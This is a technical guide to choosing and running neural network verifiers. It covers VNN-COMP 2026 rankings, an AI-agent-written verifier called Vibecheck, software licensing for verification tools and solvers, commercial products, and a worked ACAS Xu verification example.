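The table shows the regular-track results that Ladner and colleagues report, next to the 2025 rankings from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

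| Place in 2026 | Tool | Place in 2025 | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 4 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | – | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
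| 10 | ACT | – | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 6 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 7 | 450.8 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | – | 0 | 254 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck did so on 15. More than half of the 65 points between them came from a single benchmark on recognising traffic signs, where α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples.

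The seven tools that entered in both years finished in nearly the same order, except that NeuralSAT and PyRAT swapped places, as did CORA and NNV. NeuralSAT fell behind PyRAT because of the penalties. It gave enough wrong answers on two benchmarks to score zero on both. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT with about 1,866 points.

### What a deliberately simple tool can solve

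SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, without splitting any problem into cases, running on the machine that had no GPU. Konstantin Kaulen entered it partly to show what a non-expert could expect from modest equipment, and partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. MalBeWare, the malware classification benchmark, appears to be one of these. SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances and the overall winner solved all 150, so scores on it barely distinguish a good verifier from a basic one.

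The 46% depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which has tiny networks and accounts for 823 of the 1,551 instances. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 32% of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

But for an ordinary user, even 32% may be too pessimistic. SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, and plain CROWN is the first proof method SuperSimple tries. An engineer's own properties haven't been filtered this way, so they probably include more easy cases.

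### A verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University call Vibecheck "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted and an AI model wrote the program. The work took two months, and the coding agent, Claude Code, ran mostly on Opus 4.8. Bak published an account of the work in July 2026. Vibecheck then took second place in both tracks, scoring 574 points to α,β-CROWN's 600 in the extended track.

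The same two people also worked on nnenum, which Bak first published around 2020. It finished eleventh, though the comparison is a little unfair because nnenum runs without a GPU and its team entered it in only half of the benchmarks. Still, in two months an agent and two experts produced a tool that outscored almost every other, including several that had been developed for years.

Most of Vibecheck's parts are established methods: zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver for GPUs as "maybe new". Verification seems unusually well suited to development by an AI agent. Many benchmarks, along with other tools' answers, were already public from earlier years, and counterexamples are quick to confirm, so an agent can test each code change without waiting for a person.

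The competition offers some evidence that Vibecheck, an AI-written verifier, does not return false proofs. None of its answers in the regular track were marked incorrect, and the same is true of PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. Two benchmarks test for false proofs directly. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built each network from a logical formula whose answer he already knew, and Vibecheck got all 100 right. In the competition's version of SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples, Vibecheck solved 53 of 60 instances and returned no false proofs.

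Other benchmarks are less informative. On four of them, with 484 instances in total, no tool found a counterexample, so a false proof by Vibecheck or any other tool would have gone undetected. An industrial user would also worry about who will find and fix the next bug in a large program that an agent wrote so quickly.

### Who sets the benchmarks, and who tunes the tools

Six of the nine organisers work on tools that took part, and tool teams proposed many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track. Those seven don't explain the tool's lead, which is slightly larger in the published scores when they are excluded. On the other 17 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored a perfect 1,700, ahead of Vibecheck with about 1,632.

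Tuning is a more serious problem when predicting how a tool will do on a new network. Kaulen and colleagues note that in 2025 the participants fixed their settings before the organisers released the final test instances. Teams therefore couldn't tune their tools to individual instances, but they could still tune them to the kind of network and property in each benchmark. NNV's developers say they tailor its approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry separate from the main version and recommends the main version for everything except reproducing the results, so what an engineer installs is not quite the program that won. NeuralSAT's developers report running every benchmark without any tuning. Its results may therefore carry over better to unfamiliar networks, though nobody has shown that they do. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future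 editions.

People also change the networks to suit the tools. A vision transformer is a large image network that compares all parts of a picture with one another. The two in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers, use simpler normalisation, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The YOLO benchmark replaces most of the original object detector with a much smaller network and uses pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, so a tool's success on it is weak evidence that the tool can verify the detector in a real car. NN4Sys includes networks that help a database find records. In the original design, a first network decides which of several others to run next. Verifiers could not handle that step, so the proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job.

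### Why it can pay to run more than one tool

The total score favours tools that accept many kinds of network. Bright averaged 91 points per benchmark but came seventh because it entered only 11 of the 24. PyRAT entered all 24 and averaged 76. On TinyImageNet, Bright solved 140 of 200 instances and PyRAT solved 110. Someone with a convolutional ReLU network might do better with Bright despite its lower rank, although its developers presumably entered it where they expected it to work.

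PyRAT and NeuralSAT finished close together, but NeuralSAT solved more instances on the image benchmarks, such as 137 to PyRAT's 119 on CIFAR-100. PyRAT solved more on the NN4Sys networks, 163 to 121. nnenum finished eleventh but solved every instance of both LinearizeNN and the Collins Aerospace benchmark for predicting a component's remaining life.

The most extreme case is ACT, which finished tenth but returned proofs for all 200 instances of the ViT benchmark. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have a method that suits these networks, but there are reasons to be cautious about its answers. The proposers removed images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 of 200 instances. It would be sensible to have another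 tool confirm at least some of its 77 or more extra proofs before relying on them.

Researchers measure how tools complement one another by each tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of instances the group can no longer solve without it. A tool that solves few instances can still have a high marginal contribution if the others can't solve them. Matthias König and colleagues studied this on 79 networks from the perspective of a user rather than a tool developer, and found that no single verifier was best throughout. Anyone can calculate marginal contributions for the 2026 benchmarks from the public instance-by-instance results. The published totals for each benchmark aren't enough, because two tools that each solve 100 instances may have solved the same ones or different ones.

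Running several verifiers used to mean converting every network and property for each of them. DNNV, by David Shriver and colleagues, automates this conversion. The user writes the property once, and DNNV simplifies the network and translates both for the chosen verifier. It appeared in 2021 and was built around the tools of that time, such as Marabou and nnenum. Auto-Verify, a Python package from researchers at Leiden University, installs verifiers in separate environments so their software requirements don't clash, and can run them as a group.

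In 2026 the competition's organisers published their evaluation platform, which runs any entry on a local server in the same way as on the rented machines. Every entry has scripts that install it and run it on a given network and property file with a given time limit. A company could therefore run several tools on 50 of its own instances and rank them for its own network. A sensible order is to run a fast tool on every instance with a short time limit, then pass only the unsolved instances to the other tools.

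### Controllers in a feedback loop

The cases so far involve a network that receives one input and produces one output. When a network steers a vehicle, each command changes the vehicle's situation, which determines the network's next input. Verifying such a system means checking whether the vehicle stays safe over many steps.

Bounds can become loose quickly in such a loop. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, a controller returns the command u = −x/2, and each step replaces x with x + u. The state halves every time, so after ten steps it lies within 0.001 of zero. Interval bounds treat x and u as unrelated. With u between −½ and ½, they put the new state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, they put it between about −58 and 58. Zonotopes avoid the problem here because they record that u depends on x. In a real system the motion follows nonlinear differential equations, which must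 also be approximated, so some error builds up at every step even with zonotopes.

CORA and NNV can both analyse such loops. VNN-COMP does not test this ability, but another yearly event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for it. In 2026, four tools took part, on 12 problems. The participants choose the problems by compromise, and the choice may favour some tools.

Verifiers can sometimes avoid following the loop. In the cersyve benchmark, a second network marks out a set of safe states. The verifier must prove that every state in the set obeys the safety constraints and that the next step from any of them stays in the set. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe for as long as it runs, even though the proof covers only one step. Ordinary verifiers can do this because the network file includes the controller and the equations of motion. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all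 12 instances.

The tools differed more on LSNC-ReLU, a Lyapunov benchmark that also reduces stability to a single step. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties, and no other tool proved any. The α,β-CROWN developers had added a method in 2025 that they say cut the running time on Lyapunov problems in general by more than half.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **List the network's layers.** If it has only fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs, every tool in the first table is a candidate. For sigmoids, sines or similar functions, the choice narrows. On the electricity-grid benchmark ml4acopf, which has both, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40, and no other tool solved more than 19. Graph and video networks point to NNV. Binarised networks, which restrict weights or activations to −1 and 1, are a poor prospect for now: no tool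 proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, although three tools found counterexamples.

2. **Count the inputs that vary.** The number that matters is how many inputs the property allows to change. The network VGG-16 takes 150,528 values, but some of its properties change a single pixel. For about ten varying inputs or fewer, most tools are good enough, and nine of them solved at least 95% of the ACAS Xu instances. A team can then choose by convenience. With thousands of varying inputs, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck are clearly ahead. They solved 177 and 178 of the 200 TinyImageNet instances, and Bright came next with 140.

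3. **Look at the property.** Any of the tools can in principle handle robustness and simple output limits. For properties that compare two ACAS Xu networks, only α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck and CORA solved any of the 2026 instances, and α,β-CROWN was the only one to solve all 50. NNV suits questions about varying weights, or about finding every input that breaks a rule. A controller calls for CORA or NNV, unless a one-step property will do.

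4. **Check the hardware.** A team without a GPU can still use PyRAT, which came third in 2025 on the machine that had none. PyRAT also accounts for its own rounding errors when it runs on a CPU, which may be a reason to leave the GPU unused. Marabou and nnenum are further options for small networks.

5. **Decide how much an "unknown" would matter.** If some unsettled properties are acceptable, SuperSimple is a cheap first pass, and a stronger tool can take the remainder. If every property needs an answer, the tool has to be complete for the network in question, as nnenum and Marabou are for ReLU networks, and the schedule has to allow for long runs. On the hardest image classifiers of 2026, which Kaulen had trained to be verifiable, the best tool settled 38 of 60 instances in the time allowed. Someone who also needs evidence that an outside reviewer can check should consider Marabou, which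 can write out a certificate of its proof for a separate program to examine.

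## Licences and commercial products: what may be used, changed and shipped

Even if a verifier suits the network, its licence, or the licence of something it depends on, may forbid the intended use. Nearly all of these tools are free to download, so people often discover the problem late, when they want to copy one to a course server, publish a changed version or run it for a customer.

### Three licences at once

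A single verification run can fall under three sets of terms, and the user needs permission under each set that applies. The verifier's code has a licence, and so do the programs it calls, often MATLAB or a commercial optimiser (Gurobi or CPLEX). The network and its data may also carry conditions set by whoever made them.

For NNV, the licences of the software it depends on matter most. NNV is free to download, but *Installation*, a guide from VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt group that develops the tool, lists MATLAB and nine add-on toolboxes to install, for tasks from image processing to control systems. A setup command classes the toolboxes as critical, important or optional, so someone who only verifies image classifiers can probably manage with fewer. The download also includes several other projects, such as CORA, each with its own licence terms.

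The licences on networks and data are easy to overlook. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many image networks, is available only for non-commercial research and education, and lawyers disagree about whether that limit also applies to networks trained on the photographs. A network's weights can also have a different licence from its code. For example, PyPI's *nn gpt* describes an unrelated Python package whose pretrained weights are covered by a licence from the AI company DeepSeek.

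Property files can contain data too. A robustness file lists a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and the midpoint of each pair is usually the original pixel value. Anyone who publishes such a file or sends it to an outside consultant therefore also discloses the original photograph or sensor reading.

### What each kind of licence permits

| Terms | In a class | In a laboratory | In a product |
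|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, BSD, Apache) | Install, copy and change | Publish changed versions, keeping the original notice | Ship, even inside closed software, with the notice |
| Copyleft (GPL) | Install, copy and change | Publish changed versions under the same licence, with source code | Run in-house freely; anyone who receives the program must be able to get its source |
| Proprietary | Whatever the vendor allows, often free of charge | Use for research, but usually without publishing the code | Pay, and negotiate separately before shipping any of it |
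| No licence | Link to the authors' site | Ask before publishing a changed copy | Get written permission first |

Marabou's licence file contains a permissive modified BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the program under a few conditions. Copies of the source must keep the copyright notice, the conditions and a disclaimer, and compiled copies must include the same text in their documentation. A company could sell a closed-source product containing a changed version of Marabou, but it would need written permission to use the developers' names to promote the product.

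The disclaimer matters more for safety work. Marabou's developers offer the program "as is" and accept no liability for damage, so if it wrongly reported a property as proven and a product failed as a result, the manufacturer would have no claim against them under this licence.

Copyleft licences let people change and share a program on condition that the recipients get the same freedom. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers GLPK, a free solver for linear programs that nnenum uses. The GPL allows commercial use, as stated in the documentation of crabml, an unrelated program under version 3 of the licence. People have to provide source code only when they pass the program on, so an engineer who runs a GPL verifier inside a company does not have to give anyone its source code. The verified network does not come under the GPL merely because it was checked with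 a GPL program.

If a repository has no licence file, other people may be able to read the code but not be allowed to change or redistribute it, because copyright law reserves nearly all rights to the authors unless they grant some to others. GitHub's terms let users view a public repository and copy it within the site, but permit little else.

NNV seems to have no licence. Tumlin and colleagues call it open source and say they develop it openly, but in January 2026 its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, recorded no licence and no licence file. The developers plainly want people to use the tool, and a student who runs it faces little risk, but a company's lawyers will want an explicit licence. A short request to the developers may be enough to get one, because adding a standard licence file takes minutes once all the copyright holders agree.

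### Licences and dependencies of the main tools

In the table below, "public code" means only that anyone can read the source. What they may do with it depends on the licence file in the version they install.

| Tool | Own terms | Outside software | Runs without paid software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Modified BSD | Boost and OpenBLAS, both permissive; Gurobi only if the user adds it | Yes |
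| α,β-CROWN | BSD 3-Clause for its core library; separate licence file for the verifier | Gurobi or CPLEX for some problems | For most problems |
| DNNV | MIT | The verifiers it installs, each with its own licence | Depends on the verifier |
| n2v | "Fully open-source", according to its developers | HiGHS, a free solver | Yes |
| ACT | Open source, according to its developers | Gurobi, optional | Yes |
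| nnenum | Licence file in the repository | GLPK; Gurobi optional | Yes |
| SuperSimple | Public code | α,β-CROWN's core library | Yes |
| SobolBox | Public code | Nothing that needs a licence key | Yes |
| PyRAT | Closed source; free academic licence for research | None listed | Yes, but companies need a licence from CEA |
| NNV | No licence recorded in January 2026 | MATLAB with toolboxes; a choice of solvers | No |
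| CORA | Public code | MATLAB | No |
| NeuralSAT | Public code | Gurobi | No |
| Vibecheck | Public code | Gurobi | Its developers list Gurobi as required |
| Bright | Public code | Gurobi | Its developers list Gurobi as required |

The licence column in the 2026 competition report is a poor substitute for reading the licence files. Ladner and colleagues explain that it covers only outside licences, such as Gurobi's, so a dash doesn't indicate a tool's own terms. (The entry for PyRAT, "closed source CEA license", breaks that rule.) The column also conflicts with the developers' descriptions in the same report. Vibecheck, Bright and nnenum all have a dash, but the first two teams list a Gurobi licence and the nnenum team lists Gurobi as optional. Someone who chose Vibecheck from the column alone might not learn about the Gurobi licence until installation.

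Automatic licence labels can also mislead. Ecosyste.ms' *alpha-beta-CROWN* and *auto_LiRPA* list the licences of the verifier and its core library only as "other". Yet the library's developers state that they release it under BSD 3-Clause, a standard permissive licence. "Other" therefore probably means that the labelling software failed to recognise the licence file, so a person has to read it.

Ecosyste.ms lists DNNV, a program that translates problems for other verifiers, under the permissive MIT licence, but that licence covers only DNNV's own code. A user who calls ERAN through DNNV still needs Gurobi, which Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* marks as proprietary software that ERAN requires.

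In 2026, alabsystems published ny, a verifier written in the programming language Rust, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It uses no third-party solver for any verdict. Its developers describe it as research software that has not reached version 1.0, so its permissive licensing is more useful for a trial than for a product.

### The terms of Gurobi, CPLEX and MATLAB

Gurobi has long given free licences to students, teachers and researchers at degree-granting institutions. These licences cover teaching and academic research but not commercial work. Each person normally registers with a university address and activates a licence. Companies pay for a licence, usually after asking for a quote, and can request a trial first.

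The Python package for Gurobi also includes a limited licence that requires no registration. It permits only non-production use and allows up to 2,000 variables and 2,000 linear constraints, which is enough for exercises on some real networks. In the mixed-integer description given earlier, each ReLU needs at most three variables and five constraints, counting the equation for its input, so the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network need about 900 variables and 1,500 constraints. An image network with several thousand ReLUs exceeds these limits.

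CPLEX, from IBM, is also free for students and academics, according to α,β-CROWN's *Instructions for running the VNN-COMP benchmarks*.

MathWorks sells academic MATLAB licences for teaching and research at degree-granting institutions, and cheaper student licences for coursework and academic research on a student's own computer. Neither covers work for a company or a government agency. NNV requires MATLAB and some of its toolboxes. Many universities have a campus-wide agreement that includes them, so their students pay nothing for them, but a company has to pay for both.

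Academic licences restrict who may use the software and for what purpose, but they don't stop a company from reading a published proof and acting on it. It is harder to classify a university group that verifies a company's network for a fee, because the work is commercial even though it is done on campus. Joint research projects fall between academic and commercial use, and the group should get written confirmation from the vendor that a free licence covers the work before relying on it.

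### What works without a paid solver

Without a Gurobi licence, users can still verify more properties than readers might infer from the table. α,β-CROWN's guide, last updated in January 2025, covers four years of competition benchmarks. Of the nine from 2021, four need Gurobi, one needs CPLEX, and four, including ACAS Xu and the database networks of NN4Sys, need neither. The guide lists no paid solver for any benchmark introduced in 2023 or 2024, including safeNLP, TinyImageNet and the Lyapunov properties. The 2026 entry still lists Gurobi for "certain benchmarks", so some newer ones may need it.

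α,β-CROWN uses the solver mainly for mixed-integer programming on small networks. Without it, the tool can still attempt the same ReLU properties, though some runs will take longer or time out. An engineer can therefore start with the free setup, count the properties it leaves open and only then decide whether a Gurobi licence is worth the money.

VeriVITAL's *NNV* also lets users choose GLPK, Gurobi or `linprog`, which comes with MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox, as their solver. They can therefore avoid Gurobi, but they still need MATLAB.

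### MathWorks' products

The best-documented commercial product is MathWorks' AI Verification Library, which extends the company's Deep Learning Toolbox. It can check a network's robustness and compute bounds on its outputs. According to MathWorks' *AI Verification Library for Deep Learning Toolbox*, it can also generate C, C++ or GPU code for a runtime monitor. The monitor runs beside the network in the finished product and detects inputs that look unlike the training data. It complements a proof, which covers only inputs in the stated set.

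Tumlin and colleagues compared the 2025 version of the library with their own tool, NNV. The table shows how many properties each tool proved, found a counterexample for, or left undecided. The NNV figures are for its approximate star sets.

| Benchmark | Instances | MathWorks: proven / violated / undecided | NNV: proven / violated / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 20 | 0 / 3 / 17 | 10 / 3 / 7 |
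| ACAS Xu, property 4 | 20 | 0 / 1 / 19 | 9 / 3 / 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50 | 20 / 11 / 19 | 32 / 14 / 4 |
| OVAL21 images | 30 | 0 / 9 / 21 | 0 / 10 / 20 |

The library proved none of the 40 ACAS Xu properties because it had only loose interval bounds for general output conditions. It has a better method for plain robustness. On an image network for handwritten digits, the library and NNV both proved all 25 properties at each of four radii. NNV was faster at the two smaller radii, and the library was faster at the two larger ones. At the largest radius, the library took about 10 seconds and NNV took 35.

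These figures come from a competitor. Tumlin and colleagues also report 47 violations for both tools on the 62 Collins Aerospace instances, whereas the 2026 competition settled all 62 instances of that benchmark and found only 17 violations. If the instances were the same, either at least 30 of the reported violations are wrong or the columns are mislabelled. The ACAS Xu result is easier to believe because it has a clear technical cause.

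MathWorks has since filled the gap by adding an interface to a third-party verifier, α,β-CROWN, in MATLAB release R2026a. MathWorks demonstrates it on the ACAS Xu properties, the kind of problem on which the library's own method failed. Running it on a graphics processor requires a licence for another product, the Parallel Computing Toolbox. α,β-CROWN itself is free to download, so the buyer is paying for the surrounding environment. That may still be a good purchase for a team that already designs its controllers in MATLAB, because the engineers stay in one environment and can call technical support.

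### Four specialist companies

Safe Intelligence is a London company that grew out of verification research at Imperial College. The same research produced VeriNet, an older verifier that requires Gurobi. An open-source copy of VeriNet carries a warning that it is outdated and should not be used in comparisons, so it should not be used to judge the quality of a current commercial product.

LatticeFlow AI, founded by researchers from ETH Zurich, assesses AI models and their data, and much of that work involves testing rather than proof. Numalis, a French company, sells Saimple, which uses sound bounds like those described earlier to analyse how a network responds to changes in its inputs.

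Imandra sells a general reasoning system in which users write programs and prove facts about them. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used the system to build a checker for the proofs that Marabou, a neural network verifier, produces. Grant Passmore, one of the colleagues, co-founded Imandra, but anyone can examine the checker's public source code.

None of the four entered a product in VNN-COMP 2026, and neither did MathWorks, so a vendor's claim that its tool is fast or handles large networks can't be compared with the public scores. A prospective buyer can get much of the missing information from a trial, because the competition's networks and property files are public. The buyer could ask the vendor to run its tool on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, the two benchmarks that test for false proofs, along with a dozen ordinary benchmarks and 50 properties of the buyer's own network. Running α,β-CROWN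 on the same machine would provide a comparison.

A company that buys a commercial tool can reasonably expect help with writing properties, reports that managers and customers can read, fixed releases, and a supplier who must respond when something breaks. Stronger proofs are the least certain benefit. The contract should specify whether the vendor guarantees a correction when someone finds a false proof, and whether the customer may show the results to an outside reviewer.

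### Who paid for the competition

Safe Intelligence and MathWorks funded the computing for VNN-COMP 2026. MathWorks also supports the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, through a research award and sells an interface to the tool.

There is no sign that the money affected the ranking. α,β-CROWN had won every edition since 2021, a run that began well before MathWorks offered the interface, and the organisers published their result files and scoring scripts for anyone to check. The sponsors could still gain indirectly if future benchmarks suited their products, but participants vote on the benchmarks, which limits the sponsors' influence.

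### A teacher with 40 students

Marabou is the safest choice for the teacher. Its licence lets the university install it on every machine and students keep changed copies, and it needs no paid solver. SuperSimple is just as easy to run, but the teacher should look for its licence file before handing out a changed copy. n2v is another option for a class that works in Python.

If the course needs Gurobi, all 40 students can probably get free licences, but each has to register and activate one. The small licence included in Gurobi's Python package requires neither step and is enough for exercises up to about the size of an ACAS Xu network. NNV makes sense if the university has a campus-wide MATLAB agreement. The teacher should link to the developers' repository instead of putting a copy of NNV on the course page.

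PyRAT's free academic licence is for research. A class exercise may not qualify, so the teacher should ask CEA first. An engineer who attends the course for an employer may not count as a student under any of these academic terms, but can use Marabou either way.

### A laboratory that publishes its code

Suppose a doctoral student writes a new rule for splitting cases and wants to release it with a paper. If the student builds it on Marabou or on α,β-CROWN's core library, the laboratory can publish the combined program if it keeps the original notices, and can release the new parts under any licence the university accepts. If the student builds it into a GPL program, any published combination must be under the GPL.

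NNV has no licence, which makes a changed version harder to release. The student can ask its developers to add one, offer them the change, or publish only the new files with instructions for adding them to NNV. PyRAT is more restrictive still because its source is closed. The laboratory may use it for a comparison, but readers need their own licence to repeat it.

Other researchers can rerun the work more easily if Gurobi is optional. A version that falls back on HiGHS or GLPK may be slower, but readers outside a university can still use it. The laboratory also has to check the terms of the dataset behind its properties, since robustness files contain the original images. If those terms forbid redistribution, it can publish a script that creates the files from the user's own copy of the dataset. It should also put a licence file in its own repository so that the next student has clear permission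 to reuse the code.

### A supplier with a network inside a product

Suppose a supplier verifies a small control network and ships it in a device, but keeps the verifier on its own computers. The supplier can then use Marabou under its BSD licence without adding anything to the product, and the same would be true of a GPL tool.

The supplier cannot use free academic licences, even by hiring a university group to run the tool. It can buy a Gurobi licence or use a verifier that doesn't need Gurobi. To use PyRAT, it has to approach CEA. CEA's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) describes how the energy engineering company Technip Energies did this to get help with networks for critical systems. To use NNV, the supplier would need both commercial MATLAB licences and written permission from NNV's developers.

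A supplier that gives the customer a ready-to-run package of the verifier, so that the customer can repeat the proof, is distributing software. It must include Marabou's notices, provide the source of any GPL component such as GLPK, and leave out Gurobi or MATLAB unless the vendor permits their inclusion. The customer may then need its own licences. Distribution terms matter more directly for runtime monitor code, because the monitor ships in every device.

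An aircraft part may stay in service for decades, and someone may have to repeat the proof after a change to its neural network. By then, the subscription to a commercial verifier may have ended, or the vendor may have dropped the product. The part's supplier should therefore negotiate the right to keep running the old version before it builds a safety case on the results. If the verifier has a permissive licence, the supplier can archive the exact versions of the source code and solver it used, and rebuild the setup later without asking for permission.

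## Running a verification job: the ACAS Xu example

The ACAS Xu networks make a good first verification job because they are small and public, and others have already established whether each property holds. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS Xu to keep unmanned aircraft, such as delivery drones, from colliding, according to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*. The system tracks one other aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

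Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

The file names contain both choices. In ACASXU_run2a_3_2, the 3 stands for the third advisory (weak right) and the 2 for the second time value (1 second). MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* reverses this order in its general formula, but its example puts the advisory first, as does VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*. Anyone who followed the formula would load 2_3, which also exists, and the verdict, though correct, would be for a different network from the one intended.

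### Ten properties and 186 instances

Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. The table shows the results that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* reports for the company's own input-splitting method. Each network recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Proven / violated / timed out |
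|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict never has the highest score | 4 / 39 / 2 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 / 3 / 0 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Not clear of conflict | 42 / 3 / 0 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 / 0 / 0 |
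| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously weak right | Strong left | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 10 | Distant intruder | Clear of conflict | 1 / 0 / 0 |

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each proved 139 of the 186 instances and found violations in the other 47. The two instances that timed out for MathWorks are therefore true. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds per instance in 2026, so all 186 take just under six hours at worst.

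A violation does not always mean that the network is at fault. The same three networks fail properties 3 and 4. They cover cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 60, 80 or 100 seconds. With a minute or more left, "clear of conflict" may be reasonable advice even with an intruder straight ahead. Katz and colleagues at first checked some of the first four properties on only some of the 45 networks. They later checked all four on all 45, as the competition does.

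### Step 1: export the network and compare its outputs

Most verifiers read ONNX, so the user first has to export a network trained in PyTorch, MATLAB or another framework. The export can change the function the network computes without warning, for example by reordering the inputs. To catch this, the user can compare the outputs of the original and exported networks on a few thousand inputs, including the corners of the property's input set. The comparison should cover all five scores, because two networks can give the same advisory for every input while only one satisfies property 1.

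Tiny differences from rounding are normal. When the 2026 competition checked counterexamples, it allowed differences of up to 0.0001 in the outputs. On the scale of its ACAS Xu networks, that is about 0.04 points of the original score, which seems a sensible tolerance here too.

MathWorks describes an encounter that makes a good extra test. An intruder approaches from the left and would hit the drone after 100 seconds if neither turned. Network 1_1 first outputs "clear of conflict", then "weak right", then "strong right", and finally "strong left" when the aircraft are almost touching. The exported network should give the same sequence.

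MathWorks multiplies the last layer of its ACAS Xu networks by −1 so that the network chooses the output with the highest score, as most classifiers do, instead of the lowest. Anyone who exports that version and uses it with a property file written for the original networks will check the wrong property.

### Step 2: convert the units

One published version of the networks takes feet, radians and feet per second. The competition's version takes rescaled numbers:

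rescaled value = (original value − mean) / range

For property 1, the published means and ranges give the following limits.

| Quantity | Original limit | Mean | Range | Rescaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 0.6 |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | at least 0.45 |
| Intruder speed | at most 60 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
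| Clear-of-conflict score | at most 1,500 | 7.519 | 373.950 | at most 3.991 |

The scaled distance, for example, is (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6. Both angles may take any value from −π to π, which scales to −0.5 to 0.5. The unrounded output limit is 3.99113. If a user rounds it, rounding down is safer because it makes the requirement slightly stricter.

If the user writes the original numbers into a file for the rescaled network, the distance limit of 55,947.691 stands for about 3.4 billion feet, more than twice the distance to the Moon, and the drone flies at 1.26 million feet per second. If the user instead writes rescaled numbers for a network that takes feet, the aircraft are about eight inches apart and the intruder has a negative speed. In either case, an "unsat" result is a valid proof about situations that never occur.

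An error in the output limit alone is harder to notice. If the user converts the inputs but leaves the limit at 1,500, it corresponds to an original score of about 560,932. All 45 networks stay far below that, so the verifier correctly returns "unsat", as it would for a network whose score reached 500,000.

The user can also convert the network instead of the property. The original input equals range × x′ + mean, where x′ is the rescaled input, so a first layer that computes Wx + b can compute the same values from x′:

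(W × range) x′ + (W × mean + b)

MathWorks does this before it calls α,β-CROWN, and adjusts the last layer in a similar way. If the signs change too, the order of the two steps affects the result. Rescaling 1,500 and then negating it gives −3.991, but negating first and then rescaling, as MathWorks does, gives −4.031. The order doesn't affect property 6, which only compares scores, but it would shift the limit in property 1.

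### Step 3: set the options

The α,β-CROWN team published a configuration for these networks in 2023, and MathWorks lists it next to the equivalent MATLAB settings. Its most important setting splits the input ranges rather than the neurons, which works well because the networks have only five inputs. Cutting each range into eight pieces gives 32,768 boxes, which the tool can process in 33 batches at the configured batch size of 1,000.

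A batch of 1,000 is modest for networks this small. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, say the tool can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. A larger batch may therefore be faster if there is enough memory.

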